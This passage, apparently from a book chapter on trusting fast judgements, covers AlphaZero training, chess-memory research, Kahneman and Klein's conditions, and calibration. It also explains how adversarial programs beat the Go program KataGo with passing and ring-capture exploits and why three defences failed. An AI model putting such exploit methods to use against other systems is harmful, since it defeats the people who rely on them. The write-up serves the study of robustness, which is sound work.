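AlphaGo Zero also had an acceptance test. A new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually. It still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. The two programs differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the test was useless. But a training loop can evidently work without such a test when its targets are reliable enough, because the next games will reveal many of the mistakes a bad update introduces.

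The reliability comes from outside the network. The rules of Go provide a perfect simulator, which lets the search try a move, follow the consequences and take it back. They also determine who won, so the network can't improve its results by agreeing with itself. The methods in this section differ a great deal in what they get from outside:

| Method | Source of the slow answer | What comes from outside |
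|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Search with its own network | The rules and the result of each game |
| Chess without search | Stockfish | Stockfish's evaluations |
| Llama 2 distillation | Its own reasoning and a vote | The questions |
| Self-distillation | The same model with extra information | Solutions or feedback on its attempts |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | The model's own attempts | A test of each answer |

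Python plays a similar part in Absolute Zero. Other kinds of work are harder to simulate. An agent that handles customer complaints can't try a reply on a real customer, see how she reacts and then take it back. It could practise on a simulated customer, but it would learn the simulation's mistakes. Even with perfect rules, the loop trains the network only on positions like those it reaches in its own games, and strong Go programs have failed in unfamiliar ones.

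AlphaZero's search is a separate program, so training the network can misdirect the search but can't alter the program itself. A language model uses the same weights for slow reasoning and quick answers, so training that improves the quick answers can damage the slow reasoning that has to produce the next round of targets. The falls of about 10 points in Qwen3-4B's thinking mode are important for this reason. A developer who wanted to run the loop for many rounds could keep a frozen copy of the slow reasoner to produce the targets, but that copy wouldn't improve. The alternative is to test the slow mode on new problems after every round and discard any update that makes it worse.

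## When a fast judgement can be trusted

A fast judgement comes with no steps to check. To decide whether to trust it, we have to look at how the person or program learned to make such judgements and whether the present case resembles the cases it learned from.

### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, who studied both human thinking and AI, explained intuition as recognition. The expert notices a cue that brings back something stored in memory, and the answer comes with it. On this account, a doctor's hunch works the same way as recognising a friend's face.

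Much of the evidence comes from chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or slightly fewer. But the moves that occur to masters are good ones, while weaker players spend a lot of time analysing bad ones. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated this memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. The table gives the average number of pieces each player put back correctly after one five-second look.

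| Position | Master | Good amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a real game (24 to 26 pieces) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| End of a real game (12 to 15 pieces) | 8 | 7 | 4 |

When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage. All three players did worse on these boards than the beginner had done on the real positions, so the master didn't simply have a better memory.

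Chase and Simon's explanation is that everyone can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but a beginner's items are single pieces, while a master's are familiar groups of pieces, called chunks. Five chunks of four pieces, for example, make 20 pieces. The master wasn't just remembering particular games. In a further test with nine positions, he recognised four of the games but scored almost as well on the rest (79%) as on those four (83%).

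The experiment was very small, with only three players. Later studies found that strong players have a fairly reliable advantage on random boards too, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. These studies also found much larger chunks, of up to 15 pieces.

Chase and Simon concluded that years of practice replace slow, conscious reasoning with fast perception, much as AlphaZero's training stores the results of search in its network. The chess master in their study complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" and were hard to take in. So an expert can sometimes notice that his stored patterns don't fit a position.

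### The conditions for skilled intuition

Recognition can bring back a wrong answer as easily as a right one. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when recognition brings back the right one. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein had studied people whose intuition works remarkably well, but they found that they largely agreed.

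They set two conditions for trusting a fast judgement. The environment must contain stable regularities, so that the cues an expert relies on go with particular outcomes. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Maital (2009), summarising the article, stresses that a regular environment is necessary, which means that practice cannot make up for its absence.

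*Expertise*, a set of online notes on decision making, contrasts chess and poker with the stock market. If share prices already reflect all public information, that information contains no cues that a stock picker could learn to use to predict future prices. Poker involves a lot of chance, but the better play wins more often in the long run, so a player can learn.

How much practice this takes depends on how noisy the feedback is. Suppose one way of playing a hand wins 55% of the time and another wins 45%. After 10 tries of each, there is about a 25% chance that the worse play has won more often. After 100 tries of each, the chance is about 7%, and after 1,000 it is negligible. A poker player can play that many hands, but someone who makes an equivalent decision twice a year probably won't make enough of them in a career to learn which option is better.

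Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that the two conditions are connected, because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. An investor gets very quick feedback, since prices change every second, but when something she bought rises in price, she learns almost nothing about whether her reasons for buying it were good.

Kahneman and Klein also warn that feeling right is not a reliable sign of being right. If 1,000 people predict by coin flip whether the market will rise or fall each year, about 31 of them will have been right every time after five years. Those 31 have good reason to feel confident, though none has any skill. The feeling comes from how well the present case matches what the person remembers, and it is the same whether those memories are informative or just lucky. We therefore have to examine the environment and practice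 behind an expert's confidence to tell whether it is justified.

### The objection to two systems

Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized the idea that people have a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. If thought does divide this way, one might ask which system is more trustworthy.

Keren and Schul's *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009) questions whether theories of this kind are coherent and supported by the evidence. Evans and Stanovich (2013), who defend a version of the distinction, quote its central charge that these theories "lack conceptual clarity" and rest on questionable methods and too little evidence.

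One difficulty is that such theories assume a process is either fast, automatic, unconscious, effortless and intuitive, or the opposite of all five. These five properties allow 32 combinations, and a strict two-system theory is correct only if nearly all thinking falls into two of them. Driving home on a familiar road, for example, is automatic but not fast, since it takes half an hour. *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, a more recent commentary, concludes that researchers must test which properties a given process has rather than infer them from a label.

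In language models and AlphaZero, slow thinking is built out of fast judgements and can inherit their mistakes. Roitman classes language models as System 2 machines because they write their answers one token at a time. But each token comes from a single quick pass through the network, and a one-word answer needs only one or two such passes. AlphaZero's slow search likewise consists of many quick evaluations.

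This objection doesn't affect Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because they don't depend on there being two systems. They concern how a judgement was learned, so they apply to the steps of a long argument as well as to a hunch.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a weak player

Go meets both conditions about as well as any activity could. The rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a program can practise on millions of games. Strong Go programs have excellent quick judgement in ordinary play, but they also have a blind spot that a person can learn to exploit.

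Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an adversary program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights, faced weak versions of KataGo first, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but didn't use its weights.

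The researchers' first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, which worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained another adversary against KataGo with the added rule. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. The table shows how often this worked against KataGo without the rule.

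| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows are based on 50 games each. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, and KataGo still lost most of its games at that setting.

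The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so no single scale of playing strength can describe all three. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several other strong programs in the same way.

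In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A chess master who is troubled by an "unreasonable" position at least knows that something is odd, but KataGo's estimate was as high as in a game it was about to win.

The ring positions probably never came up often enough in KataGo's practice. A program that plays against itself meets only the situations that its own style produces. If it misjudges large rings as safe, its opponent does too and won't attack them, so the mistake doesn't lose games and training doesn't correct it. This adds to Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The activity as a whole must be regular and well practised, and the practice must also include cases like the one at hand. Someone reviewing an ordinary game can therefore rely on KataGo, but someone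 using it against an opponent who is looking for its weaknesses can't, because that opponent can steer the game towards positions it has rarely practised.

### Three defences and what broke them

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new version that searched only lightly. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new versions. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

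In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again after another year of KataGo's training, along with two others. For one of these, they spent nine rounds training KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have learned a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on a big ring. A transformer can relate distant points directly, and theirs was strong enough to win two of three games against professionals.

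| Defence | Best new attack at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, as of May 2024 | Won 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Won 42% |
| Transformer network | Won 78% |

All three attacks used rings. The transformer's result suggests that the type of network isn't the cause, so self-play is a likely one, although a much deeper transformer might do better. The researchers also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

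After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against one known attack is easy, but the defence doesn't carry over to the next variant, even when a person can hardly see the difference. Rings vary in size, in the shape of the space they enclose and in the condition of the stones trapped inside, so just three sizes, three shapes and three conditions make 27 kinds.

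None of the three defences held against a newly trained attacker, whereas a person who has lost to the ring attack once can be told what to watch for. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to generate attacks with less computing, since the attacking half of their arms race took 18 times as much as the defending half. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while somebody is trying to exploit it.

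### Judgement about research

Quick judgement is harder to trust in research than in Go, because research fails Kahneman and Klein's second condition. A researcher deciding which idea to pursue may wait months for the outcome, and the outcome is noisy. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A researcher who finishes four projects a year gets 40 such decisions in ten years. In the poker example, after 40 hands split evenly between the two plays, there would be about a 21% chance that the worse play looked better.

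Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the judgement of AI agents on the central questions of two real papers. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the tables given to a model no longer resemble the ones it was trained on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The researchers behind the original papers then graded what the agent wrote.

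The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

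Failing a small test is only weak evidence that an idea doesn't work. Suppose 30% of ideas like these would work, and a small test detects 40% of the working ideas but also wrongly passes 5% of the useless ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 180 working ones and 665 useless ones would fail. An idea that failed would still have a 21% chance of working (180 out of 845), down from 30%. With a larger test that detected 90% of working ideas, that chance would fall to about 4%. The agents treated failure in a small test as if it were strong evidence, although both had spent less than half of their model-use budgets.

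The agents also received plenty of criticism. Each could send its draft to a copy of the model that acted as a referee, and this referee never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but listed them alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach. When one outside reviewing tool was more lenient than the others, they gave its praise too much weight.

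This pattern fits the two conditions well. An agent finds out within minutes whether its code runs, and models can practise on millions of such cases. They have had far less chance to learn whether an idea is worth a week of work. But the fit doesn't prove that feedback is the cause. The agents also misjudged time and ignored instructions about page limits, problems that a better scaffold might correct.

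Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, but they have not yet tested stronger models. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cited comparisons in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time. A model might choose well at a single step and still fail to notice that a whole project has gone wrong.

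The human forecasts in this experiment weren't very good either. Before it began, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their collaborators to predict what would happen. Of the 11 who answered one question, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen. People have had little practice at forecasting what a new kind of system can do.

A laboratory could give its models better practice by having them predict the result of every experiment before it is run. Hundreds of experiments would then clearly show whether hundreds of predictions were right, many of them within hours. This would train a model to judge what will work, but judging what is worth trying would still depend on other researchers' judgements, which are slower and noisier.

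### Deciding when to stop and think

A system that can tell when to think longer doesn't have to trust its quick judgement in every case. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) give three reasons for an AI system to switch from fast to slow thinking: the fast method has found no answer, a mistake would be dangerous, or somebody needs an explanation. They argue that the system needs some form of introspection to switch, because it has to estimate how hard the problem is and how well its own methods suit the problem.

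Whether to think longer depends on whether the expected loss from a quick answer is greater than the loss from the extra thinking. Suppose a quick answer has a 4% chance of being wrong and a mistake loses 50 points. The expected loss is 0.04 × 50 = 2 points. If thinking longer loses 3 points, it isn't worthwhile, even if it would remove every error. It would become worthwhile above an error rate of 3/50, or 6%. If a mistake lost 500 points instead, the expected loss would be 20 points, and thinking longer would be well worth it.

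Thinking rarely removes every error, so the full rule is to think longer when

(error rate of the quick answer − error rate after thinking) × cost of a mistake > cost of thinking

KataGo would have failed both parts of this rule. It estimated its chance of losing at below 1%, so with a penalty of 50 for a mistake, the expected penalty would have seemed to be less than 0.5. Because its search relies on the same network, an hour of search per move prevented only 28% of its losses to the ring attack.

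The rule needs an honest error rate. A system is well calibrated if it's right 96% of the time when it claims to be 96% sure. But even perfect calibration on average can hide the cases that matter. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, claims to be 96% sure of each, and gets 40 wrong. Its calibration is perfect. Now suppose that 950 of the questions were ordinary, with 20 errors, and 50 were unusual, also with 20 errors. With the costs above, and assuming that thinking always gives the right answer, the three possible policies compare like this:

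| Policy | Cost of thinking | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never think longer | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Always think longer | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Think longer about the unusual questions | 150 | 1,000 | 1,150 |

A system can use the best policy only if it can recognise an unusual question. If an opponent could send it only unusual questions, its error rate would rise to 40%, and it should then always think before answering.

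Developers can train a system to state honest probabilities by choosing the right penalty. Suppose an answer is right with probability q and the system states a probability r. If the penalty is the squared error, its expected value is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to the stated confidence r is 2(r − q), where q is the probability of being right, so the expected penalty is smallest when r equals q. If q is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected penalty of 0.16, while claiming certainty gives 0.20. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right gives no such incentive to report uncertainty accurately.

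Penalties of this kind don't guarantee accurate estimates outside the training data. AlphaZero learns to estimate a game's result by minimizing squared error, and KataGo learns from the results of its games in a similar way. This training makes their estimates accurate on average for positions like those in training, but KataGo still estimated a 99% chance of winning games it was losing.

Roitman's guide, citing earlier research, describes the confidence that language models express in words as notoriously poorly calibrated, and it lists calibration under changed conditions as an open problem. A system that acted on this stated confidence would often misjudge whether it needed to think. The referee in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment correctly rejected both papers, which looks more encouraging, but the experiment included no good paper to test whether the referee would reject everything.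 The agents' behaviour also shows that a warning is useless unless the system changes what it does in response.

A record of checked answers is a better basis for trust than stated confidence, though it takes time to build. If 4 of 100 checked answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%, so it may or may not exceed the 6% above which extra thinking is worthwhile. With 40 wrong out of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 3% to 5%, and the system can safely skip the extra thinking. The record has to come from similar cases, so the system has good reason to slow down on a new kind of problem, for which it has no record.

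Disagreement between judges can also be a warning. Comparing several quick answers from one model takes little compute, but they will agree on any mistake the model makes consistently, so a judge with different training is more useful. In the Go games, the adversary's estimate of who would win was less confident than KataGo's and changed much more slowly. A program that compared the two estimates could have detected the gap well before KataGo lost the ring, but only because somebody had already trained a network on games of that kind.
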